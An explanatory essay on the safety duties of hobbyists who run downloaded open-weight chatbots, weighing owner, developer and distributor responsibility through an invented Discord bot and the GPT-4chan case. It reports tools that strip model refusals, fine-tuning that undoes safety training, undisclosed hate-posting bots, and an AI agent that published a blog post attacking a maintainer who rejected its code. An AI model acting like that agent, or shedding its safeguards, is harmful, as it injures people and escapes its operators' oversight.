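# Safety responsibilities of hobbyists who put downloaded chatbots online

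## How one person puts a chatbot online, and who else is involved

A hobby chatbot is a conversational program that an individual makes available to other people for little or no pay. Hobbyists have run such programs since the 1990s, when they wrote the replies by hand. Today a hobbyist can download an open-weight language model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, give it a character and connect it to a chat service. The hobbyist may do all this alone, but companies and volunteers have already shaped how the model replies. Who should be held responsible for a harmful conversation depends partly on what each party controls.

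Mira is an invented bot that illustrates the ordinary case. It is a friendly character built on a model with eight billion parameters, which runs on the graphics card in its owner's home computer. The owner offers it in a Discord server (a community on the chat service Discord) with 300 members, some of them teenagers. It receives 5,000 messages a day, about 17 per member. Windows Central (2026) cites estimates that about 28% of all teens use Discord, so it is realistic to include teenagers in the example.

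### From downloaded file to chat message

Mira begins as a file of weights, or parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It has eight billion of them, which at 16 bits each take up 16 gigabytes, more than many home graphics cards can hold. The usual solution is quantization, which stores the parameters at lower precision, for instance as 4-bit integers (*OpenMarkX*, 2025). This shrinks the model to about 4 gigabytes. A hobby bot listed in the software index Ecosyste.ms has nearly the same set-up as Mira. Its settings point to a compressed file of the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

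A program called a runtime, such as Ollama or llama.cpp (both free), loads the model file and answers requests. The hobbyist then writes a system prompt, the text that the model receives before each conversation. In Ollama's *Modelfile Reference*, one line of the sample configuration picks the weights and another sets the character: "You are Mario from super mario bros, acting as an assistant." A persona can be that short, or it can run to pages of name, age, gender, manner and backstory.

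The runtime puts the system prompt and the user's message into a template, and the model continues the resulting text. Nothing in this process forces the model to follow the system prompt. Mira's owner may write that Mira never flirts with anyone under 18, but whether the model complies depends on its training and on what the user types.

A front end connects the runtime to the place where people chat. An early version of *llmcord.py*, a free program for Discord, did this in one file of about 200 lines. When a member mentions the bot, the program gathers the recent messages in that chain of replies, adds the system prompt, sends everything to the model and posts the model's response. The owner can limit the bot to certain channels or to members with certain roles, but a blank setting admits everyone. Leaving the roles blank also allows private messages, which no other member sees. The program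 is still in use; Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* records an update in August 2026.

Discord is the host platform, the service on which people meet the bot. It controls the accounts and decides which bots may read the text of messages. Since 10 June 2026, according to Discord's *Getting Started with Privileged Intent Review*, the owner of an app that reaches fewer than 10,000 users, as Mira does, can switch on message access without applying for it. Larger apps go through a review, which Discord's *A Note to App Developers* presents mainly as a check on access to user data. The owner of a bot with forty times Mira's audience would have to explain why the bot reads messages and what it does with them, but might never be asked how it behaves with teenagers.

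The owner also cannot see which members are teenagers. KIRO 7 reported that under the age checks Discord announced in February 2026, members cannot see each other's verification status.

### Who controls what

The model file on the owner's computer is often the work of several people. A model developer trains the original, usually with some safety training that teaches it to refuse certain requests. Other people alter it, compress it and upload the result to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21% of Hugging Face downloads were of models that someone had fine-tuned (trained further on chosen examples), and 7% were of models that had gone through two or more rounds of modification.

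*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined the family trees of 1.86 million models and found that model cards, the descriptions that accompany the files, are shorter for altered models than for the models they came from, and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Altering a model can also weaken its safety behaviour. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) treats this as a supply-chain risk for organisations, which may reuse altered models without repeating the original safety work. Hobbyists face the same risk and have fewer ways to check for it.

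Some people deliberately remove a model's safety behaviour to make a safety-modified model, a version that refuses less. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original safety-modified models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. Three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies. Because the copies are stored in separate accounts and on separate sites, they stay available after a hub takes down the original. Mira's owner might choose a safety-modified model for an innocent reason, such as wanting a chatbot that will play a villain, and might not learn from the model card what else the change affected.

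The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that how a developer releases a model determines how much control each party keeps. If the developer runs the model on its own computers and sells access, every request passes through its systems. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor what people ask. The developer hears of problems when someone chooses to report them, for instance in the hub discussions and Discord channels that *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes.

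| Party | What it controls | Access to Mira's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Original training, safety behaviour, licence | None |
| Modifiers and republishers | Changes to the weights, compressed copies | None |
| Model hub | Which files it stores and lists | None |
| Runtime authors | Default settings, including who can connect | None |
| Hobbyist | Choice of model, persona, audience, filters, off switch | Full, if the hobbyist keeps logs |
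| Host platform | Accounts, message access, rules for bots | Messages that pass through its service |
| User | What to type and what to do with the reply | Their own, and those in open channels |

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) identifies a similar set of parties and concludes that responsibility should be spread across model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers. Mira's owner is an application developer, as is a company with a legal department. Much of the disagreement about hobbyists is over whether the two should have the same responsibilities.

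### What a botmaster could read in advance

Many older hobby bots ran on AIML (Artificial Intelligence Markup Language), a format of hand-written patterns and replies. Richard Wallace created it for a bot with the name A.L.I.C.E. The basic unit is a category, which pairs a pattern with a reply. Here is one from Wallace, in *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E*:

```
<category>
<pattern>HELLO</pattern>
<template>Hi there!</template>
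</category>
```

A visitor who types "hello" gets "Hi there!" every time. Other categories send "hi", "howdy" and "hola" to the same reply.

A.L.I.C.E. had about 41,000 categories, each containing a reply, when Wallace described it. The botmaster, the person who writes and maintains a scripted bot, could read every reply before any visitor did, which would take about 114 hours at ten seconds each. The software also logged messages that had matched only a vague pattern, and the botmaster wrote better replies for them, starting with the most common.

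Botmasters approved every reply their bot could give without knowing every conversation it would appear in or choosing who would receive it. Any message that began "I need help" and had no closer match drew the answer "Can you ask for help in the form of a question?" Wallace was pleased that this suited requests for help with both a Linux installation and a troubled marriage. Someone who wrote that they needed help because they were thinking of suicide would have received the same answer, unless the botmaster had foreseen that message and written a pattern for it. When nothing matched, the bot picked a stock line at random. Wallace's sample list of these lines includes "What are you wearing?", and he estimated that about half of A.L.I.C.E.'s visitors were under 18.

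Some older bots, like language models, produced replies that no author had written. An article in Game Developer distinguishes scripted bots from those, like Cleverbot, that store what people type and reuse it in chats with others. AIML later moved a little in that direction. *AIML 2.0 Working Draft* (Wallace, 2014) lets a bot learn new categories during a chat, and one of the two learning commands makes them available to every visitor. The botmaster still decides whether to use those commands.

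Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* that no one can fully explore a language model's possible replies before release, because their range is vast and depends on the conversation so far. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Wallace cites, calculates that if about ten words can come next at each point in a sentence, there are some 10^20 sentences of up to twenty words. Reading them all at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years.

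Most of those sentences will never appear, and a hobbyist who tries a few hundred prompts will learn a good deal about how Mira usually behaves. Rare replies are harder to catch. At 5,000 messages a day, a reply that occurs once in 10,000 messages will appear about every other day. Botmasters used to read the log afterwards, but at ten seconds per exchange, that would take nearly fourteen hours a day.

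### Four kinds of trouble

Users may abuse the bot. Bergman and colleagues cite research showing that people's messages to chatbots are often abusive, and note that users of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, deliberately tried to provoke it. An insult sent to Mira privately may hurt nobody, but in a shared channel 300 people can read both the insult and Mira's answer. Bergman and colleagues also cite a UNESCO report's concern that an answer that plays along with sexist abuse may reinforce the stereotype behind it.

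The bot may also harm the person talking to it. It can produce an offensive reply, agree with an offensive remark, or give poor advice in a medical emergency. A lonely user may come to rely on it. This kind of harm can happen without hostility on either side, and it is hard to spot from complaints because the user may be content with the conversation.

Third parties who never spoke to the bot are harmed when a user uses it for fraud, hacking or harassment. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that build on safety-modified models and classed 411 of them as explicitly malicious, though an AI model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy by hand. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a program that strips a model's refusals in minutes, told NPR that criminal use follows from what AI models are, "namely, tools". By that reasoning the user is to blame, but this only partly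 fits Mira, because a member who asks Mira for a cruel message about a classmate is using a tool on the owner's computer, under the owner's settings.

Finally, users' conversations may leak. The runtime llama.cpp has a debugging page that displays the text of current prompts, and its documentation warns against enabling that page on a live service. UpGuard (2025), a security company, found that about a third of the llama.cpp servers it located on the open internet had the page enabled. By checking two of those pages once a minute for a day, the researchers collected 952 separate messages, many from long erotic roleplays.

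An owner who reads the logs also exposes users' conversations, though only to one person. Wallace retells a story about ELIZA, the early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, in which a secretary was outraged to learn that its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, could read what she had typed. Mira's owner has to weigh users' privacy against their safety, because reading conversations is one of the few ways to discover that the bot is harming someone.

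### When a private toy becomes public

While the owner is Mira's only user, the person who chose the model and wrote the prompt also bears most of the risk. TechInformed notes that Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on by default, so a chatbot run with it starts out in this state.

The public reaches Mira through its front end. The runtime can stay closed to outsiders, and everyone who talks to the bot needs a Discord account, which the owner can block. But changing one network setting opens the runtime to outsiders, and anyone who finds its address may then be able to use the model without an account or Mira's front end. Scans have found well over 100,000 Ollama installations reachable from the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* contrasts such self-hosted models with commercial services, which have central monitoring, access controls and measures against abuse.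 Some owners may not realise what they have opened, and UpGuard remarks that hobbyists may not worry about the security of "a toy app in their personal lab".

By either route, the risk now falls on people who did not choose it. Members of the server, some of them minors, cannot see Mira's system prompt or tell whether someone has altered the weights. The bot keeps answering while its owner is asleep or at work, and the log on the owner's disk records private things that other people tell the bot. Offering a bot to others can also give the owner a legal role, such as "provider" or "deployer" under the EU AI Act or "operator" under California's law on companion chatbots.

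People disagree about who should be responsible for Mira, even when they agree on all of this. Some say it is whoever runs the bot, because that person chose the model, the persona and the audience, and can switch the bot off. Others place the main duty on the developers and distributors of models, because their decisions affect thousands of hobbyists at once and they are better able to test for harm. Still others think individuals should have only light duties, because requirements suited to a company would end the hobby and do little to stop people who mean harm.

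## The view that whoever runs the bot answers for it

The case for holding the hobbyist responsible is older than downloadable language models. In the 2010s many people wrote small programs that posted to Twitter automatically, usually as jokes or art, and some pestered or insulted strangers. Several bot-makers wrote about what they owed those strangers, and held that a bot's maker is responsible for what it does, including what the maker didn't intend.

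### What Twitter bot-makers expected of each other

The early rules were mostly about leaving people alone. In *Basic Twitter bot etiquette*, Darius Kazemi (2013), who had made many bots, told bot-makers not to mention or follow users who had not opted in, not to post under existing hashtags and not to exceed Twitter's rate limits. He also accepted responsibility for what his own bots said, even very simple ones, in an interview quoted in *What does it mean to build bots ethically?* (Rosenberg, 2016). He made his bots seem "as inhuman and alien as possible" because he thought a nasty remark would then hurt less.

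Martin O'Leary's guide *Ethical bot-making* argues for this view. O'Leary calls a bot an extension of its creator's will. The creator may give it a persona, but the bot is still a set of instructions to a computer, and whoever gave those instructions is responsible if they lead to harm.

Automation makes the harm worse. Someone who tells an off-colour joke can notice the reaction and stop, while a bot may repeat the joke hundreds of times a day for years. O'Leary's example is Robot J McCarthy, which answered tweets about communism with put-downs in the style of a mid-century American anti-Communist. It had posted two and a half million times, and many people felt harassed by it. Mira, the invented Discord bot, speaks only when addressed, so it would not intrude in this way, but it would still repeat its owner's mistakes. If a badly worded system prompt spoils one reply in a thousand, members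 will receive about 1,800 bad replies a year at 5,000 messages a day.

O'Leary blames users who deliberately turn a bot to abuse, but also puts part of the blame on a maker who never considered the possibility, since everyone knows that the internet has trolls. When makers object that nobody can prevent all harm, O'Leary replies that some bots should not be made: "A bot which does not exist harms no-one." In *Making ethical bots, over at Motherboard*, Parker Higgins (2016) describes dropping a plan for a bot that would draw on old sheet music from the New York Public Library after finding that much of it was extremely racist.

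The person who runs a bot is sometimes not the person who wrote it. Motherboard reported in 2015 that Dutch police had questioned Jeffry van der Goot after his Twitter bot posted "I seriously want to kill people." The bot generated random sentences from his old tweets, and a bot-maker called Wxcafe had built it for him. The police went to the owner, who took the bot down at their request. The security company Malwarebytes said that the owner of such a bot has "little control over what will be said". David Fraser, a Canadian lawyer consulted by Motherboard, thought criminal liability would depend on whether the person had intended harm or been reckless. O'Leary asks for more than the criminal law does, because a maker can be responsible for a bot's output without being malicious or reckless.

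O'Leary's argument that a bot's replies are an extension of its owner's will fits language models less well than it fitted Twitter bots. Mira's owner wrote a system prompt, but other people trained the weights that turn it into replies, so it is a stretch to attribute every reply to the owner's will. The points about automation, foreseeable abuse and the option of not building do not depend on who wrote what. A bot-maker called Thrice made another point that does not depend on this, in a discussion published by Autostraddle. Thrice said that machine learning may spare people from writing scripts, but someone still has to design the interaction.

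### Control and no-fault liability

In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, argues that responsibility for a harm should fall on whoever controlled the choices that made it possible, because they could have changed the outcome. Anyone may copy Drupal, and if a site owner uses it to run a fraudulent website, Buytaert holds the owner responsible, not the Drupal project. The project has its own responsibilities, such as handling reports of security flaws properly.

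Under this principle, the hobbyist bears a large share of the responsibility for a chatbot, but others bear some too. Buytaert holds model developers responsible for testing and release, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with American drink-driving rules. States set alcohol limits for drivers, and in many of them a bar can also be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. Mira's owner is in the bar's position but, unlike a bartender, cannot see whether a customer is fourteen or in distress.

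*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a stricter proposal. It would hold whoever sets a model running liable for its actions as if they were that person's own, regardless of fault. One example is a private individual who runs DeepSeek, a Chinese model, on a home computer. The author argues that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent a harm bears full responsibility for it, because that party will then spend its effort on prevention rather than on paperwork showing that it was blameless.

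A commenter on the post added that if people are liable only when negligent, they have a reason not to look for problems, because evidence that they knew of a risk can count against them. For example, the owner of Mira's log might feel safer leaving it unread under a negligence rule, but not knowing about a problem would be no protection under a no-fault rule.

Other commenters objected to the proposal's criminal penalties. They argued that a dog owner may have to pay for a stranger's stitches after a bite, but that it would be absurd to treat the owner as having attacked the stranger on purpose. Companies would mostly face fines, whereas individuals might go to prison, and one commenter predicted that anyone sensible would set up a limited company just to run a bot. The author agreed that the law should be more lenient with individuals, which is hard to reconcile with the original argument.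 If hobbyists are best placed to prevent the harm, leniency weakens their incentive to do so, and if they are not, the argument gives no reason to hold them responsible for all of it.

### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 hundreds of AI researchers publicly condemned one bot-maker, Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight language model, on posts from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where many users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. The data came from a set of 134.5 million posts that Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues released for research in *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020). Kilcher named the result GPT-4chan and called it "the most horrible model on the internet". It took roughly three months to develop, according to Andrey Kurenkov's account in The Gradient (2022).

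Kilcher then connected the model to bots that posted on /pol/ without disclosing that they were automated. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) reported that nine of them wrote around 15,000 posts in 24 hours. By Kilcher's count, this was more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. The bots' total passed 30,000 within a few days.

Kilcher's connection seemed to originate in the Seychelles, and users soon noticed someone apparently there posting in thread after thread. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, describes users who suspected a government agent or a team. Empty posts revealed that bots were involved. The bots had learned from people who posted pictures without text, but they could not attach pictures.

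On 3 June Kilcher published a video about the project. He also released the trained model on Hugging Face, code for running it on a server, and a website where anyone could try it. He did not release the code for the bots. The model card warned that the model was very likely to produce hate speech, and advised against using it in the real world without strict limits on scope, impact and duration.

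Hugging Face at first kept GPT-4chan available. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained why in *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page. He called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but thought researchers could learn from the model and its test results. The company had switched off the tool that let visitors try the model on the page, and was working on a "gate" to restrict access. Several people replied that the model should come down until the gate was ready. Hugging Face rushed the gate out, applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon afterwards disabled access completely. The Algorithmic Bridge describes the block on downloads as indefinite.

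By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, when the gate did not yet exist. Kurenkov points out that Kilcher could have sent the model to researchers on request, as he offered to do with his logs of the bots' conversations.

On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning the deployment. Liang and Reich (2022) accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as detecting it, but said that Kilcher's use of the bot did not "meet any test of reasonableness". By 5 July, 360 people had signed, including Antonis Papasavva and Savvas Zannettou, two of the researchers who had published the 4chan data. Some observers thought the response excessive. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst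 AI ever?* described a condemnation letter aimed at one independent researcher as "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour".

### Kilcher's defence and the replies

Kilcher repeatedly asked his critics to name one concrete harm. He told Vice that he was a YouTuber playing a prank, and that nobody on 4chan was "even a bit hurt", given what they already read there. Os Keyes, a doctoral researcher at the University of Washington, replied that the harm was plainly foreseeable, so there was no need to wait for an example. A Twitter user, Jonathan Mannhart, compared Kilcher to a polluter who asks which case of lung cancer his smoke caused.

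The comparison fits because a victim would have been very hard to find. 4chan's users are almost all anonymous, and its old threads disappear. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, argued in the Hugging Face discussion that many of the forum's users were teenagers, and that no ethics board would have let researchers expose them to such material without their knowledge. The claim that /pol/ was already toxic also doesn't account for people outside the board. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016) had found that hateful content from /pol/ affected conversations on other platforms.

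None of these replies identifies anyone the bots injured. Roman Ring, a DeepMind engineer, suggested that the bots might have pushed somebody "over the edge", which is possible but speculative. But their deception and the volume of their posts are beyond dispute. They also had a small lasting effect. Mellor reports that users kept accusing one another of being bots after Kilcher had removed his.

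Kilcher also argued in his defence that people could do nothing with GPT-4chan that they couldn't already do with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. Kurenkov answered that a model already tuned to produce slurs saves work for anyone who wants to build a hate bot. In *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile* (2022), Kilcher told The Verge that the hard part was the bot code, which he had withheld.

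Later events partly support his view. frzr-labs' *Yotsuba* remakes GPT-4chan with a newer model and a cleaned version of the same data, so others could repeat the work. Its makers offer the weights only to researchers, institutions and safety teams they can verify, and forbid showing the output to people who have not agreed to see it. Kazemi had asked Twitter bot-makers for much the same thing in 2013.

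But this second defence only covers the release of the model. Kilcher's bots wrote these posts, even if other people could have written 30,000 hateful ones. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, told him in the same discussion that "the bots you make speak for you". Cramer had tried the model four times with harmless prompts, received an unacceptable reply three times, and estimated from this that perhaps 20,000 of the posts were toxic. Four attempts are far too few to support that number, although even a tenth of it would be 2,000 posts.

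Kilcher also pointed out that GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Kurenkov noted that all three did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so the improvement could mean that GPT-4chan's answers were more random. In *Automated Trolling* (2022), the writing scholar Annette Vee is more generous and credits Kilcher with exposing a weak test, but he could have done that without posting anything on 4chan.

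Kilcher eventually told The Verge that, if he had to criticise himself, "I mostly would criticize the decision to start the project at all". He said he could have spent the time on something equally influential and better for the community. This is close to O'Leary's advice that some bots are better left unmade, though it falls well short of admitting harm.

### What Mira's owner controls

GPT-4chan is an easy case for this view. Kilcher was an expert who chose the training data, knew what the model would write, and hid the bots' nature from the people who encountered them. Mira's owner has done none of this. The owner does have control over Mira, but more over some aspects than others.

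| Matter | What the owner decides | What the owner cannot determine |
|---|---|---|
| Running the bot | Whether Mira is online, and when | What happens to replies that users have already copied |
| Model | Which file to download | What earlier training or alterations put into it |
| Character | Mira's name, age, manner and rules | Whether a particular reply keeps to them |
| Audience | Which channels and roles have access, whether private chats are open | Members' real ages and state of mind |
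| Records | Whether to keep logs and read them | What a user does after the conversation |
| Complaints | Whether members can easily reach a human | Whether someone who is harmed gets in touch |

The owner has the most control over whether Mira runs and who can talk to it. The owner alone decides whether to open private chats to every member of a server with teenagers on it, and whether to give Mira a flirtatious persona. No model developer could have prevented either choice. Under Buytaert's principle, the owner is clearly responsible if either one leads to harm.

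This view is less clear about a single bad reply. Buytaert mainly discusses software agents, which use a model to take actions such as deleting an article. The person who sets up an agent can require human approval before it acts. Mira only writes messages, which can do harm as soon as someone reads them, and no one with a job could approve 5,000 a day by hand. The owner controls the conditions under which Mira replies, and learns what it said only afterwards, if at all.

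AI Incident Database's *Scott Shambaugh* records that in February 2026 an AI agent named MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Shambaugh, who helps maintain the plotting software Matplotlib, after his project rejected the agent's code. The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and apologised. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the owner called the agent project a "social experiment" and said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication.

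This does not excuse the owner, on the view that whoever runs a bot answers for it, because the owner started the agent and left it unsupervised. Shambaugh did receive an apology, but he could not identify the person who sent it. Holding the owner responsible does little for the injured person if nobody can find the owner, which is a good reason to follow O'Leary's advice and give every bot an obvious human contact.

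### Control without competence or means

The main weakness of this view is that people can control something without knowing how to make it safe. Mira's owner can rewrite the system prompt in a minute, yet may not know which wording would help a distressed fifteen-year-old. The owner can choose among thousands of models, but the model card may not describe how an alteration affected the one they pick. A company can pay people to test and monitor its product. Kazemi told Motherboard that making a bot is "almost like you're signing up for a customer service job", and a hobbyist has to do that job unpaid, after work.

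Vee raises a related problem about standards. Liang and Reich appealed to the norms of "the AI community" while admitting that the community had no norms yet for releasing models. Vee describes their statement as a few hundred credentialed researchers writing to thousands or perhaps millions of enthusiasts. Many of them belong to no institution that could train them or review their plans.

Supporters can reply that when Mira harms a member, the harm is just as bad if the owner is an amateur. They can also point out that switching a bot off takes no expertise. An owner who cannot make Mira reasonably safe for teenagers can keep them out or stop running it.

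This is a strong reply when the danger is serious and the owner has reason to know of it. As a general rule, it would end almost every hobby chatbot, because nobody can guarantee that a language model will never produce harmful text. O'Leary does not go that far. O'Leary's guide asks makers to weigh a bot's benefits against its harms, and allows that they will make mistakes. Its advice is to monitor bots, use word filters despite their gaps, and take down any bot that the maker cannot fix. Mira's owner could do all of that. It amounts to a duty to take care and to act when something goes wrong, which is much less than being responsible for everything the bot produces as if the owner had written it.

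## The view that model developers and distributors carry the main duty

On this view, most of the work of preventing harm belongs to developers and, to a lesser extent, to the hubs and runtimes that distribute their models. Mira's owner may not know how to make a language model safe, but the company that trained it has staff, computing power and test data for that purpose. People who hold this view can accept that the owner is responsible for opening private chats to teenagers and still think the developer should have done more before releasing the model.

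### From dependence to duty

When SentinelLABS scanned the internet for exposed Ollama installations, the same three model families (Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2) ranked highest on every measure. SentinelLABS calls this pattern a "governance inversion" because accountability is spread across thousands of people with computers at home, who depend on a few models from a few laboratories. Regulators usually expect the opposite, a central service that draws on many suppliers. They can put pressure on the company that runs such a service, but they often cannot identify the owner of a home server.

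SentinelLABS recommends monitoring after release, channels for reporting vulnerabilities and coordinated responses to misuse, but it does not conclude that developers should carry the main duty. The case for a duty also depends on what developers can do that hobbyists cannot.

Testing is the clearest example. Suppose a thousand hobbyists run bots as busy as Mira on the same model, and the model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 replies. Together the bots will give about 500 dangerous answers a day. A hobbyist who tries 300 prompts before launch has roughly a 3% chance of seeing one. If the prompts resemble what people really type, a developer who tries 100,000 should see about ten, and can correct the model before anyone downloads it.

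Hobbyists also know little about how others made the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a regulated user of AI may not know about risks its suppliers created. Suppliers may keep the information confidential or not know of the risk themselves, or the risk may appear only when someone combines several suppliers' work. Mira combines a developer's weights, a stranger's compression and the owner's persona, so it could have a risk of the third kind even if nobody made an obvious mistake.

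Finally, a safeguard trained into the weights reaches everyone who downloads them, including Mira's owner, who might never hear of a filter that has to be installed separately. Anyone who has the model can also trivially disable such a filter, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

Developers have to make open-weight models safe before release because they cannot recall the files afterwards. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own computers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because existing copies would have kept working.

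Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that developers "hold primary responsibility for building safeguards into open-weight models", a conclusion that SentinelLABS does not draw. They call developers the first line of defence and want them to assess each model's risks before release, and to offer the riskiest models only to verified researchers or through controlled environments.

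Their main concern is advanced models that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They expect open release to remain appropriate for most systems, probably including a model small enough to run on a home graphics card. Their principle applies to Mira, but their main remedy would not affect it. More usefully for hobbyists, they report that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages developers of open-weight models to document them clearly and tell downstream users about the risks.

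### What developers can build in

Developers have two main ways to build a safeguard into a model, neither of which is permanent once other people have the weights. They can remove harmful material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, or train the model to refuse certain requests.

Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have usually undone the second kind of safeguard within dozens of steps of further training, though the most resistant methods lasted several hundred. Some models with filtered training data have withstood thousands of steps, but even an attack that long may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Developers can therefore make tampering more inconvenient but cannot prevent it.

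This matters less for Mira than for a weapons-related model, because Mira's owner does not want to remove the safeguards. The bigger difficulty is that filtering training data works best against harms that a hobby chatbot is unlikely to cause. Such a chatbot is much more likely to insult a teenager than to explain how to culture a pathogen. According to Casper and colleagues, removing whole scientific fields from the training data can produce lasting protection, while filtering out toxic language does not. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, similarly find that filtering may do more to prevent help with weapons than to prevent offensive text.

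Mira therefore depends mostly on ordinary safety training to deal with insults, flirting and bad advice. That training may be less effective in an altered copy, since fine-tuning a model can accidentally weaken its safety behaviour even when the data is harmless.

### What developers say they do

Casper and colleagues also checked which safeguards developers describe in public. They chose the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that released foundation models (large models that others can adapt) in 2025. They read the technical reports and model cards for each organisation's most downloaded model or model family as of October 2025, looking for five kinds of safeguard that matter particularly when anyone can download the weights.

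| Safeguard | Which of the ten mention it |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | Granite-3.3 in a full section; gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano and Phi-4 in a paragraph; Qwen3 and Gemma3 in one to three sentences |
| Training the model to resist tampering | None |
| Testing what the model does after tampering | gpt-oss, in a separate paper |
| Releasing the model in stages | None |
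| Making copies traceable, for instance with watermarks | None |

The documents for DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, Llada-8B and GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five. Llama, the most common family in SentinelLABS's scans, was not among the ten.

Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may use a technique without mentioning it, and they did not judge how well any of the techniques worked. They also left out ordinary safety training and separate filters, which probably matter more to the members of Mira's server than watermarks do. The survey therefore shows that developers publish little about protecting models after release, but not how any of these models would answer a distressed fifteen-year-old.

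Poor documentation is still a failing on this view, because hobbyists need good documentation to choose a model. Developers are harder to blame for leaving out safeguards that barely work yet. Bengio and colleagues describe the technical methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models as immature, and Casper and colleagues add that companies currently have little incentive to improve them. A duty to use the best available methods would change less than it appears to unless developers also had a duty to develop better ones.

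Some developers, including Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA, also publish guard models, which label messages or replies as safe or unsafe. These are useful, but the hobbyist still has to find a guard model, connect it and run it alongside the main one. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, note that some developers disclaim liability for changes that other people make to their models, and cite OpenAI's business terms as an example.

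### Why each maker looks to the next

Engineers often sincerely believe that safety is the job of someone further along the supply chain. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm but usually thought preventing it was up to someone else.

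One engineer who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer had used it to produce gun barrels, and did not see how he could have stopped that. Another, who had built translation demonstrations from open-source components, did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because he had not written it. He did not expect to deal with biased translations either, because "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead at a virtual reality company worked much closer to his product's users, but was relieved that programme managers kept him away from them.

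Widder and Nafus did not think these people were making excuses. They trace the attitude partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that the maker of one part can ignore the details of the others. This saves work, but it also makes it feel normal to ignore what happens to the people the finished software affects. Twenty-seven interviews cannot establish how common the attitude is, and the researchers conducted them before ChatGPT brought chatbots to a mass audience. But the interviews show how a harm can go unaddressed even though everyone involved knows about it. Mira's owner is the last maker in the chain, and could only leave the members of the server to deal with any harm.

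Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the problem also lies in how companies organise the work. Several organisations contribute to one result, but none controls the whole, and each can see only a short way along the chain. The paper calls this limit the "accountability horizon". A fault in a shared component spreads to every product that uses it, and the people who notice the fault may be unable to tell where it began. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the outcome as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another.

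Cobbe and colleagues write mainly about cloud services, whose providers can cut off a customer if a bot is harming people. The developer of a downloaded model gave up that power when it released the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) therefore suggests that policymakers consider how a developer releases a system when they decide who should address its harms. For an open-weight model, this means that most of the developer's duty falls before release and most of the bot owner's falls after it.

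*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would divide the rest of the responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Mira's developer knows most about the training and could have tested the model at scale, while the owner chose the persona and the audience. The proposal still holds the regulated user primarily responsible, so it supports giving developers a larger share of the responsibility, but not all of it.

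### Proposals for regulating those who adapt models

Williams and colleagues consider what governments in the EU and the UK should do about "downstream developers", meaning anyone, including individuals, who modifies a model somebody else made. They compare three approaches, which governments could combine.

Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, for instance by requiring them to register, test their modified models and report incidents. Regulators could then act against the person who made a dangerous change. But the rules would also cover a very large number of people, many of whom could not afford to comply or would expect never to be caught.

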